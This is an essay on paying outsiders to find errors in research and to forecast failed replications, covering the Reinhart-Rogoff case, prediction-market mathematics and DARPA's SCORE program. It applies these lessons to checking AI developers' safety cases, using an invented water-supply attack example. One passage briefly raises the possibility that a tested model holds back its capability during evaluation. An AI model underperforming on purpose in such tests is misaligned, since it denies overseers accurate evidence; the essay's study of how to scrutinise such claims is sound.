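# Paying Scientists to Find Errors and Predict Failed Replications, and What This Suggests for Reviewing AI Safety Claims

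## Why anyone pays for error-finding, and what an AI safety claim is

Published research contains errors, and academics get little reward for finding them. A few programs have tried to change that by paying people who find flaws in papers or correctly predict which findings will fail when someone repeats the study. Companies that build advanced AI systems also make claims that need checking, chiefly that a system is safe enough to release. Experience with the scientific programs is relevant to how outsiders might check those claims.

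### The Reinhart and Rogoff error

In January 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff presented a paper called *Growth in a Time of Debt*. They took data on 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, sorted each country's years into four bands by public debt relative to GDP, and compared average growth across the bands. Growth averaged roughly 3% to 4% a year in the three lower bands and −0.1% in the top band, where debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the 90% figure, including Paul Ryan in the US House of Representatives and Olli Rehn at the European Commission.

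Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, chose Reinhart and Rogoff's paper for a class assignment to reproduce an economics article's results, but he could not reproduce them. As he recalls in the BBC's *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon*, he assumed that the mistake was his, because a student was more likely to be wrong than two well-known professors. His teachers assumed so too, and one of them, Robert Pollin, pushed him for about a month before believing him, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). The data that Reinhart and Rogoff had posted online were not enough to show who was right, because they did not show which series, years and methods the paper had used. In April 2013 the two economists sent their working spreadsheet, and Herndon saw that a formula that should have averaged rows 30 to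 49 stopped at row 44. It left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, so only 15 of the 20 countries entered the calculation.

The famous spreadsheet slip caused only a small part of the error. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recomputed average growth in the high-debt years and got +2.2%, where Reinhart and Rogoff had reported −0.1%. They traced the gap to the slip, to a small copying mistake and to two decisions by Reinhart and Rogoff. The two had left out some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given every country equal weight, however many years it spent in the high-debt band. This left New Zealand with a single year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as Britain's 19. If the copying mistake is set aside, correcting only the spreadsheet slip gives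 0.3%, and correcting only the weighting gives 1.7%.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but denied that it affected their central message. They defended their weighting, with some justification. A country's successive years tend to resemble one another, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year, as Herndon and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who looked at the cells could confirm the spreadsheet error, but the weighting, which competent economists could still dispute, changed the result more.

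### Why reviewers miss such errors

In peer review, journals normally send a paper to outside experts, who judge whether it is important and credible. Romero (2014) points out in *When Economists Make Mistakes* that the Reinhart and Rogoff paper appeared in conference proceedings, which editors read but do not send out for formal review. Blaming peer review for that paper would therefore be unfair.

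Reviewers would probably have missed the slip anyway. The statistician Victoria Stodden explained in *What the Reinhart & Rogoff Debacle Really Shows* (2013) that reviewers do not usually check whether a paper's computations produce the results it reports, and hardly can without the data and code. She recalled three economists who examined 152 papers from a single journal in the 1980s. They received adequate data and code for nine and could fully reproduce about four. Stodden also wrote that apparently nobody had checked Reinhart and Rogoff before Herndon did, but the statistician Andrew Gelman corrected her in the comments, saying that people had tried and got stuck for lack of data. One was the economist Bill Mitchell, who failed to obtain the published numbers in 2010, wrote to Reinhart and got no reply. He could not tell whether the paper was wrong or he had put together a different dataset.

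Access to data and code is better now, at least in economics. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (February 2026 version) requires authors to supply both before acceptance, and a data editor runs checks on them. Such a rule would have made the spreadsheet public three years earlier. It might still not have exposed the error, because the faulty formula reproduces the published number and someone had to read the formula itself to find the mistake.

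Reviewing a paper takes hours, and journals rarely pay reviewers for that time. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that the average review takes six hours and that reviewers worldwide spent about 130 million hours in 2020. Reviewers still miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received a paper containing nine deliberately inserted major errors of method. They found 2.58 on average, and training barely helped.

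Checking published work is also risky for the checker. The University of Bern's *ERROR*, a program begun in 2024, pays reviewers to look for errors in influential published papers. Part of its rationale is that checkers have little to gain and much to lose. Those with the right technical skills are often doctoral students or junior researchers, as the program's organizers told Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, and the authors they would have to criticize are often senior to them. Herndon fared well, but he had the support of two professors by the time he wrote to Harvard.

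Software can now do much of the work of finding errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested eleven AI systems and settings on them. The best caught 71, at about 30 cents a paper, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something whose absence a careful reader should notice. He ran the tests between March and June 2026, so current systems may well do better. He did not measure false alarms, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some idea of how common they are. Experts examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers and upheld 83.2%, so about one flag in six was wrong. AI makes it cheaper to search for errors, but an expert still has to judge each flag, which costs as much as before, and there are more flags to judge.

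### Reproduction, robustness check, replication

Herndon and his teachers called their work a replication, a word researchers have used for several different things. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the nonprofit Center for Open Science, acknowledges that some of the Center's own "Reproducibility Projects" were what most people call replications. It gives the definitions the Center adopted for SCORE, a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, to test whether people and machines can predict which findings replicate.

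An invented study shows how the three terms differ. A clinic picks 200 of its 400 patients at random and texts them before their appointments. It reports that 80% of the texted patients turned up, compared with 70% of the others.

A *reproduction* runs the same analysis on the same data to check the reported result. Someone takes the clinic's 400 records, does what the paper describes and looks for the ten-point gap. If the authors' spreadsheet skipped 50 patients, the gap may be six points instead.

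In a *robustness check*, the checker keeps the 400 records and runs other reasonable analyses on them, such as counting a rescheduled appointment as kept or dropping the patients whose phone numbers were out of date. If the gap disappears in half of these analyses, it depends heavily on the authors' choices.

A *replication* tests the same question on new data, in this case from another 400 patients, perhaps in another town. It can fail even if the clinic's analysis had no errors, because chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in fifty such studies.

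In these terms, Herndon attempted a reproduction, which failed, and he and his teachers then did a robustness check. Neither required new data. A result that passes one kind of test can still fail the next. For example, the clinic's arithmetic could be perfect even if its ten-point result was due to chance.

### Paying for a flaw, paying for a probability

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer of money for each confirmed flaw that someone reports. Software companies such as Microsoft and Google make these offers to hackers, and ERROR borrowed the idea for research papers. Malte Elson, the psychologist who leads ERROR, uses Herndon's discovery as his example of what is wrong with the present arrangement: "We cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors," he told Nature. To earn a bounty, the claimant has to demonstrate the flaw, for example by pointing to the row where the formula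 stops. Somebody then has to adjudicate, which means deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and how much to pay for it. With software this is often easy, since the company's engineers can run the attack and see whether it works. The formula that stopped at row 44 would also have been easy to adjudicate, but the weight given to New Zealand would not have been.

A *replication market* pays for a correct probability. Traders buy and sell shares in a claim, such as that the text-message study will replicate, and each share pays $1 if it does and nothing if it does not. If the price is 40 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to gain 20 cents on each share and buys. Buying pushes the price up, so onlookers can read the price as the traders' joint estimate of the probability. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*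 (2026) describes how one of the teams in SCORE collected forecasts this way. Traders don't have to say, or even know, what is wrong with the study. A general suspicion of small studies is enough. But somebody has to carry out a replication to give the market a resolution, the event or ruling that settles the forecast and decides who gets the money.

### What an AI safety claim is

An AI safety claim is a developer's statement about the harm its AI system might do, for instance that the system cannot help an amateur build a weapon or that its safeguards will hold. Developers have begun to set out such claims in *safety cases*, a format from older industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan,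 2026) traces the format to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety policies. Typically the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

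In an invented example, a developer wants to release a model but worries that it could help someone with little training shut down a town's water supply by breaking into the computers that control it. The safety case has four parts.

1. A test score. The developer gave the model 200 tasks, each resembling one step of such an attack. It completed 12, or 6%.
2. A calculation from the score. To allow for luck, the developer rounds 6% up to 10%. An attack takes four steps in a row, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.
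3. An argument that the test would have revealed the danger. The tasks were realistic, the developer writes. Its engineers tried hard to get the model's best performance, and they saw no sign that it was holding back.
4. A forecast that serious harm is unlikely. The developer expects at most ten serious attempts in the first year after release, and so puts the chance that any of them succeeds at no more than 1 in 1,000.

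A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, breaks or weakens a step in a safety case. Suppose an outsider reads the test logs and finds that 30 of the 200 runs crashed before the model started. The score should then be 12 out of 170, about 7%. Anyone with the logs can confirm the flaw, but it doesn't affect the later steps of the safety case, because the developer had already rounded the score up to 10%.

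A more damaging objection is that the calculation gives the attacker only one try at each step. With ten independent tries at each, the chance of getting past a single step rises from 10% to about 65%, and the chance of getting past all four rises to about 18%. The developer might answer that failed tries would alert the staff at the waterworks, and may be right. As with the dispute over New Zealand, nobody can settle this by pointing to a spreadsheet error.

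A critic of the third part might show, or only suspect, that the same model completes 80 of the tasks when given better software tools. Feakins and colleagues raise a related objection to current AI safety cases. They argue that these cases present a system as safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong, whereas aircraft engineers rely on careful decisions throughout the design, with testing as one step among many.

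The forecast takes a year to settle, and a year without the event would prove little, since that would be the likely result even if the true risk were 1 in 20. Real cases may involve far smaller probabilities. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues count a risk as unacceptable once the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million, and no market could run long enough to test that figure.

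Anyone who wants to pay outsiders to check a document like this must therefore work out who decides whether a reported flaw is real, and who would take part. The developer of the water-supply model knows the system best but also wants to release it. Herndon needed a semester to spend on the problem and a file that only the authors could send him. Whoever looks for the crashed runs will need the test logs and a reason to spend weeks reading them.

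## How a replication market works, and what the experiments found

Since 2012, researchers have used markets to bet on the replication of well over a hundred published findings, most of them in psychology and economics. Before trading starts, someone has to plan the replication and write down what will count as success.

### From a paper to a bet

In 2015 a group of economists prepared to repeat 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, describe how they turned each paper into something people could bet on. They picked one statistically significant result per paper, normally the one its authors had emphasized most. A replication team then wrote a plan, sent it to the original authors for comment and posted the revised version online before running the experiment.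 The team had to recruit enough participants for at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. To count as a success, the replication had to find an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect.)

Traders could read the replication plans. The original authors could not trade. The people running the replications did not see the prices until they had finished, so the betting could not influence their work.

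A written rule decides who gets the money, but scientists may still dispute the result. In 2018 many of the same researchers reported on replications of 21 social science experiments. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues record several complaints made after the results were in, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. One set of original researchers objected that the replicators had tested the wrong finding. Another pointed out that their participants had memorized a new six-digit number for each word they saw, while participants in the failed replication kept the same number throughout. The replicators thought this was an implausible explanation for the failure but could not rule it out, and under the rule anyone who had bet on failure still won.

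### The market maker

In an ordinary market, a trader needs someone to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson saw two problems with this in small markets. If one person knows something about a study and everyone else knows they are uninformed, nobody will take the other side of the bet. And because one trader's gain is another's loss, a sensible person should wonder why a stranger is offering the bet at all. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) proposed replacing the stranger with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and can lose only a limited amount of a sponsor's money.

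The version that most replication markets use is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, analyses in detail. The program keeps count of the shares it has sold in each outcome and feeds the counts into a cost function:

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i/b))

Here q_i is the number of shares sold so far in outcome i, and b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. A trader who buys shares pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of the next sliver of a share in outcome i is

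p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

A replication has two outcomes, so there are "yes" shares and "no" shares, and their prices always add up to $1. Before any are sold, each costs 50 cents. The larger b is, the more money it takes to move the price.

Suppose a market opens on the invented text-message study. The sponsor sets b at 100, and a winning share pays $1. A trader suspects the clinic was lucky, puts the chance of replication at 40%, and spends $10 on "no" shares.

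Before the trade, C is 100 × ln(1 + 1), or $69.31. The trader's $10 raises it to $79.31, and solving for q gives 19.09 "no" shares, at an average of about 52 cents each. The price of "no" rises from 50 to 54.8 cents, which implies a 45.2% chance of replication. The trader collects $19.09 if the replication fails, a profit of $9.09, and loses the $10 if it succeeds.

These magnitudes are realistic. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) used the same formula with the same b. Spending $10 moved the price from 50% to about 55%, and spending $100 moved it from 50% to 82%. The sponsor's risk is also modest. With two outcomes and an opening price of 50%, the market maker can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.31 per study, however many people trade.

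### Why honest trading pays, and when it stops paying

The trader in the example could have spent more. Each additional share costs slightly more than the last, so someone who puts the chance of failure at 60% should keep buying until the price reaches 60 cents. The table shows the results for three stopping points, with the average profit calculated as if the trader's 40% estimate is correct.

| Chance of replication implied by the price when the trader stops | "No" shares bought | Cost | Profit if the study fails | Average profit |
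|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.2% | 19.09 | $10.00 | $9.09 | $1.45 |
| 40% | 40.55 | $22.31 | $18.23 | $2.01 |
| 30% | 84.73 | $51.08 | $33.65 | −$0.24 |

A trader earns the most on average by moving the price to match their own belief. Hanson reaches the same result by treating each trade as a new forecast that replaces the last one. The trader earns b × ln(new probability / old probability), using the probabilities of the outcome that occurs. With b = 100, moving the market's probability of failure from 50% to 60% earns 100 × ln(0.60/0.50), or $18.23, if the study fails. A forecaster paid this way does best on average by reporting an honest probability.

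The argument assumes that traders care about average profit and have enough money to act on their beliefs. The table also shows that a trader expects to earn only $2.01 for correcting a ten-point error, which is barely enough to pay for the time it takes to read the abstract and too little to pay for checking the statistics. Each correction of that size ties up $22.31, so someone with $100 to spread over about 20 studies could afford only four.

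The economics markets had another source of distortion. Camerer and colleagues explain that tokens traders had not invested by the end were worth nothing. This rule encouraged people to trade, but it also gave them a reason to pay more for shares than they thought the shares were worth. If a share is worth 60 cents on average, a trader who could keep unspent money would expect to lose by buying it at 65 cents, but a trader whose tokens are about to expire would still gain from the purchase.

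Having few traders is less of a problem than in an ordinary market, because the program can trade with just one person. But the price then reflects only that person's opinion, and the last trader with $100 to spend can change it a lot.

A market that never resolves has a worse problem, because its traders are never paid. Hanson assumed from the start that somebody could eventually verify the answer "with little controversy". The experiments mostly met that condition by design.

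### What happened when researchers traded

Dreber and colleagues ran replication markets on 44 studies in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which was repeating experiments that three leading journals had published in 2008. They opened one set of markets in November 2012 and another in October 2014, each for two weeks. The traders were psychology researchers, from graduate students to professors. There were 47 in the first set and 45 in the second, and each received $100 to trade with. Fourteen of them were also working on replications and could not bet on the results of their own.

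The markets correctly predicted the outcome of 29 of the 41 completed replications (71%), if a final price above 50% counts as a prediction of success. Before trading, participants estimated in a survey the probability that each study would replicate. Their average estimate was right in 23 of 40 cases (58%). Giving more weight to people who said they knew the topic well lowered the figure to 50%.

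The 71% is only 10 percentage points better than the result of predicting that every study would fail to replicate, which would have been right for 25 of the 41 studies, or 61%. The traders were too optimistic overall. Their average price was 55%, but only 16 of the studies, or 39%, replicated.

Dreber and colleagues also used the prices to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true. The median was 9% before the original study and 56% after it. In a blog post, Gelman (2015) liked the idea of the markets but objected to this step. He thinks the probability that a psychological hypothesis is "true" generally has no real meaning, because an effect can be large in one setting and negligible in another. His objection doesn't apply to the prices themselves if readers treat them only as estimates of the chance that a particular replication will meet a particular criterion.

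The economics markets did worse. Camerer and colleagues gave each of 97 traders 100 tokens worth 50 cents each. The traders expected 75% of the 18 experiments to replicate, and 11 did, or 61%. No final price was below 59%, so the markets predicted that every study would replicate, and their accuracy was simply the replication rate. The survey averages were also all above 50%, but they ranked the studies somewhat better than the prices did. Their correlation with the outcomes was 0.52, against 0.30 for the prices. Eighteen studies are too few to conclude much from this difference. The economists calculated that even if every price had been exactly the right probability, they would have had only about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation.

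*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these two experiments with two later ones. One of the later ones ran markets on the Nature and Science experiments, where the replicators took extra care to avoid false failures. They first recruited enough people to detect an effect three-quarters the size of the original. If the result didn't replicate, they recruited more, until they had enough to detect an effect half the original size. Thirteen of the 21 experiments replicated. Market prices predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly (86%), the best result in any of these projects, and the survey also got 18 right.

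The other was Many Labs 2, in which 60 laboratories in 36 countries and territories repeated 28 psychology experiments, according to The Scientist's *Half the Time, Psychology Results Not Reproducible*. The markets covered 24 of the 28. With so many participants, the organizers could use a stricter rule for counting a replication as successful, a p-value below 0.0001, and 11 of the 24 met it. The markets predicted 18 of the 24 outcomes correctly, and the survey predicted 16. The outcomes were unusually reliable. Brian Nosek, who led the project, said the failed replications "tended to fail everywhere".

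Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 replications from all four projects, of which 49% succeeded. The markets correctly predicted 75 of the outcomes (73%) and the surveys 68 (66%). Traders were too optimistic overall, with an average price of 63%. When the final price was below 50%, 28 of 31 studies failed to replicate. When it was higher, 25 of 72 failed, though some of those may have been real effects that the smaller replications missed. Even so, low prices predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted success.

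The most recent experiment is reported in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026). Traders bet on whether well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate when students at the University of Hong Kong repeated them. Half of the original papers had been cited more than a thousand times. The first round, in December 2019, had 64 traders, and the second, in September 2020, had 50. Each trader had $50. Sixteen of the 28 experiments replicated (57%), fewer than the average market price (70%) or the average survey answer (65%) had implied.

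Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. The 0.43 estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 0.07 to 0.69. The correlation also differed greatly between the two rounds, at 0.08 in the first and 0.56 in the second. The survey's correlation was 0.26, too weak to distinguish from zero. The markets and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly.

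The forecasts look worse when measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The markets scored 0.22 and the survey 0.24. Someone who knew only the overall replication rate, 57%, and gave that answer for every study would have matched the survey. Chandrashekar and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance, and for eight of the studies the rule for success combined several tests, which made forecasting harder. They conclude that markets complement replications but cannot replace them.

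The next table compares the five projects. Its last column gives the score a forecaster would have got by giving the same answer for every study and happening to choose the answer that scored higher.

| Project | Replicated | Average price | Markets right | Survey right | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers from 2008 (41 studies) | 39% | 55% | 71% | 58% | 61% |
| Economics experiments (18) | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
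| Many Labs 2 (24) | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Nature and Science (21) | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| Classic experiments (28) | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% | 57% |

Researchers can evidently predict, to some extent, which findings will replicate. Their accuracy varied a good deal between projects, but each project included only 18 to 41 studies, so it is hard to tell how much of that variation was luck.

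### Did the trading add anything to a survey?

A survey is far simpler to run than a market because it needs no trading platform, and in these projects the organizers did not pay for accurate answers. If a survey works nearly as well, the money spent on a market is hard to justify.

The markets were only slightly better than the surveys at yes-or-no predictions. They got 75 of 103 right, against 68 for the surveys, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this gap could easily be chance. The two tied on the 28 classic experiments, and including those brings the totals to 93 and 86 out of 131.

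The markets do better than the surveys on a finer measure, the average error, which is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. In the pooled data it was 0.384 for market prices and 0.423 for survey averages, a statistically significant difference. The gap arises largely because prices move closer to 0 and 100%, while averaging many people's answers pulls the forecast towards the middle. But this can be corrected without running a market. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a vote for or against replication and used the share of "for" votes as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39, almost level with the markets. They compared several such methods on the same data, so the best result may slightly overstate the survey's accuracy.

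These experiments don't isolate the effect of money. Traders could win money, but unlike survey respondents they could also watch the price, learn from one another and concentrate on the studies they felt sure about. The survey also always came before the market. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that people who expect to trade may think harder about their survey answers, so a survey without a market might be less accurate than these were. They suggest randomizing the order in future experiments.

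The accuracy of the forecasts may not have depended on the forecasters' willingness to trade. In the economics project, 140 people completed the survey and 97 of them went on to trade. Camerer and colleagues found that the survey responses tracked the outcomes about equally well with or without the 43 who dropped out.

An alternative to both methods, which needs no forecasters, is to predict that a finding will replicate whenever its original p-value is 0.005 or less. In the pooled data, 74% of such findings replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Those rates imply that the rule would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. Much of what the traders knew was therefore printed in the papers, though market prices still carried more information than the rule, since they correlated better with the outcomes (0.58 against 0.46).

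A later project tested this more directly by using the p-value to set the opening price. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that the opening prices correctly predicted 76% of the replications, the final prices 69%, and the survey average 72%. The differences are too small to show that trading made the predictions less accurate, but there is no sign that it improved them.

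For a sponsor who already has a group of willing experts, then, the sensible choice is to survey them and also check the p-values. A market would be justified only if it had some benefit these experiments did not measure, such as attracting people who would ignore the request without a chance to win money.

### When nobody has promised a replication

Nearly every study in these experiments had a team lined up to replicate it. Traders knew that the result would come, usually within months, and that the organizers would pay out based on it. But in the first psychology markets, Dreber and colleagues settled the bets after five months, and if a replication was late, they paid out at the market price. On those studies, a trader could make money just by guessing what the other traders thought.

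Most published claims have no team to replicate them. Liu, Gordon and colleagues faced this problem when they ran markets for SCORE, which could test only a small fraction of its claims. In *Replication Markets* (2020), they warn that traders who can guess which claims will be tested may focus on those and neglect the rest. If prices determine which claims are tested, a trader can also push a price up or down to get a favourite bet settled.

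Their proposed remedy is a decision market, in which prices and chance both influence which studies are chosen. Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried a version of this with 162 social scientists and 41 online experiments. The traders knew that the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random would get a replication attempt. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. So researchers can still sort strong findings from weak ones when some bets will never be settled. This was a mild test, though, since 26 of the 41 studies got a replication attempt. Here too, a survey would have given much the same ranking, as its answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the prices.

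Forecasters' accuracy may also depend on having a published result to examine. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* describes markets in which 39 participants traded on 22 hypotheses that were being tested for the first time, and it found little evidence that the markets could predict the outcomes. The sample was small, and an unfamiliar kind of statistical analysis may have confused participants. But they also lacked an original p-value, which had been informative in other markets. A developer's claim that its AI safeguards will hold usually lacks a comparable statistic.

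The experiments also don't show that a market makes people investigate. In the pooled data, Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the total improvement in accuracy came within the first hour of trading. The traders had recently answered a survey about the same studies, and they seem mostly to have acted on opinions they already held. Those opinions were good enough to rank psychology papers. In the invented water-supply case, traders acting on existing opinions could set a low price for the developer's safety claim without anyone opening the test logs and finding the 30 crashed runs.

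## The SCORE program: forecasting thousands of published findings

The markets described so far each covered a few dozen studies at most, and replication teams were ready to test most of them. SCORE's organizers collected forecasts on about 3,000 published findings. They knew from the start that they could test only a small fraction, so they needed a way to pay people for forecasts about findings that nobody would test.

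### What DARPA wanted and who did the work

The US Department of Defense uses social science to plan, choose investments and model how societies behave. In its description of SCORE (quoted by Liu and colleagues), DARPA warned that these findings vary greatly in how well they hold up when independent researchers repeat the studies. According to The New York Times (2026), DARPA's Adam Russell wondered whether artificial intelligence could predict which studies to trust, but scientists first had to gather much more data on replication.

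DARPA divided the work among separate teams. The Center for Open Science sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing, and coordinated the replications. Two teams collected human forecasts. Replication Markets, led by Charles Twardy at the contractor Amentum, used surveys and markets, while repliCATS, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, used structured group discussion. Three more teams built automated predictors. The forecasting teams neither chose the claims for testing nor ran the replications used to judge their forecasts.

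The main argument for forecasting was that it cost less than replication. The economist Anna Dreber recruited forecasters through *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog. One reader objected that science means replicating findings, not guessing which ones will replicate. A member of the team replied that a forecast cost about $660 at that stage, mostly in salaries, compared with roughly $10,000 for a full replication. At those prices, forecasting 3,000 claims would cost about $2 million, and replicating them all would cost about $30 million. The team hoped to reduce the cost of a forecast to below $100.

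### A round of Replication Markets

Forecasting began in August 2019 with a round on 12 general questions, such as what share of all SCORE claims would replicate and whether economics would do better than psychology. Ten more rounds followed, each covering about 300 individual claims. Forecasters spent the first week of each round answering surveys on their own and the next two weeks trading.

For each claim, they saw a short summary with the key statistics and could click through to the full paper. They predicted whether the claim would replicate, with success defined as in most of the earlier markets. Some replicators would collect new data, and others would use an existing dataset that the original study had not used, such as economic figures from later years. The organizers set each opening price from the original p-value, so traders could earn money only by improving on a forecast based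 on the p-value alone.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, expected about 5% of the claims to be tested, while Liu and colleagues expected about 250 tests, or 8%. The Center for Open Science was to choose the claims at random, so traders couldn't get a claim tested by moving its price.

In practice, chance only partly determined which papers were replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports that replicators had 1,500 eligible papers, started on 198 and finished 164. Whether a replication went ahead depended on money, feasibility and finding a researcher with the right skills. Psychology supplied 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of the completed replications. A trader could therefore have made a fair guess at which bets would pay out by considering which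 studies would be easy to repeat.

Replication Markets announced its payouts to traders in late 2021, more than a year after the last round. The payouts totaled $142,000 on 121 resolved questions, according to the *Forecasting Newsletter* (2021), whose author won $809. Of these questions, 12 were general and 30 concerned papers about COVID-19. The other 79 were about ordinary claims, less than 3% of the 3,000.

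The delay also meant that traders went through all ten rounds without learning how accurate they were. An ordinary market shifts money and influence over prices from people who judge badly to people who judge well. That could not happen here because no claim resolved during trading. The rewards were also small, since $142,000 spread over all 3,000 claims is less than $50 a claim, shared among everyone who traded it.

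### Paying for answers that nobody will check

The organizers scored the survey answers without waiting for replications. They used a method called *surrogate scoring*, which replaces the missing result with an estimate built from other people's answers.

Gordon and colleagues describe a three-step method for scoring a forecaster. The organizers first use the other forecasters' answers to produce a stand-in result for each claim, "replicates" or "fails". They then estimate how often these stand-ins are wrong, using everyone's answers to all the questions. Finally, they adjust the forecaster's score to cancel out those errors on average.

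The adjustment is easiest to follow if the stand-in is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. Call that error rate e. Let S₁ be the forecaster's Brier score if the claim replicates and S₀ the score if it fails. When the stand-in is "fails", the forecaster receives

[(1 − e) × S₀ − e × S₁] / (1 − 2e)

and when it is "replicates", S₀ and S₁ change places.

In the invented text-message study, a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of replication would have a true Brier score of 0.16 if the study failed and 0.36 if it replicated, where lower is better. If the stand-in is wrong 30% of the time, the formula gives 0.01 for a stand-in of "fails" and 0.51 for "replicates". Both numbers are more extreme than the true scores to offset the stand-in's errors. If the study would really fail, the forecaster has a 70% chance of scoring 0.01 and a 30% chance of scoring 0.51, which averages 0.16. If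 it would really replicate, the average is 0.36. Any single score may be badly off, but over hundreds of claims the errors should largely cancel, and an honest forecast gets the best score on average.

We can estimate how often the stand-in is wrong, without knowing any right answers, from how often forecasters agree. Two forecasters who are each right 90% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree on 82% of claims. If each is right only 70% of the time, they will agree on 58%.

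The method then depends on forecasters making independent mistakes. If most of them trust the same misleading statistic, the method counts their agreement as accuracy. Someone who has found a flaw that everyone else missed will probably get a poor score on that claim, and would do better to predict what the others think. In the water-supply case, a forecaster who had read the test logs and found the crashed runs would be scored against a stand-in built from the answers of people who hadn't. Surrogate scoring can pay people for careful judgment on questions where the crowd is roughly right, but it is a poor way to pay them for finding errors the crowd missed.

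It also gives people a reason to collude. In the eighth round, the organizers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. If the organizers had kept those surveys, some forecasts would have changed and the attackers would have won some prizes, though the organizers thought the damage was smaller than they had feared.

The prizes for forecasters were small. For the opening survey, the organizers set aside $960: $80 for each of the top six forecasters, $40 for each of the next six and $20 for each of the twelve after that. They reserved another $4,320 for the opening market, which they would share out once the replications were done.

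### Who took part, and how they judged

The opening survey drew 226 people. Gordon and colleagues report that 80% were academics, most of them in early or middle career, and only 7.5% were senior. More than half were interested in psychology and 44% in economics, while about a tenth chose political science, education or sociology, so some fields had few people who knew them well. The third who had worked on a replication expected fewer findings to hold up than the rest did.

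About 217 people made 1,729 trades on the opening round's 12 questions. After two rounds on individual claims, Liu and colleagues wrote that more than 1,500 people were eligible to take part, but only about 150 were active. With 200 or 300 claims open at once, traders could spend very little time on most of them.

One of the most successful forecasters, who blogs as Alvaro de Menard, described his approach in *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It*. He spent about two and a half minutes on each of 2,578 papers, or some 107 hours in all. He finished first in three of the ten survey rounds and six of the ten market rounds. No replication results were out when he wrote, so these rankings did not yet show whether his forecasts were correct.

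De Menard had no training in the fields he was judging and thought he didn't need any, because he believed anyone could see the problems in weak papers. His example is a study of 23 people whose main result has a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and appears only under a particular combination of three conditions. He saw no need to examine the data or study the statistical methods in depth, which was also sensible given that he was paid less than $50 a claim at best.

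De Menard also notes that a finding can replicate and still be worthless. Suppose a researcher observes that people use umbrellas when pavements are wet, and implies that wet pavements cause umbrella use. Anyone who repeats the study will get the same result. A trader who spots the false reasoning earns nothing, because the replication will have the same flaw. He also complains that the organizers sometimes chose an uncontroversial claim from a paper whose central experiment was doubtful. He guessed that about half the papers would replicate and that only half of those were worthwhile.

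This is one man's angry account. He is sure that most researchers who publish weak papers know the work is weak, but he spent only two and a half minutes on each paper, which is hardly enough time to learn that. He is still a good source on what the scheme rewarded, because he adapted to it better than almost anyone.

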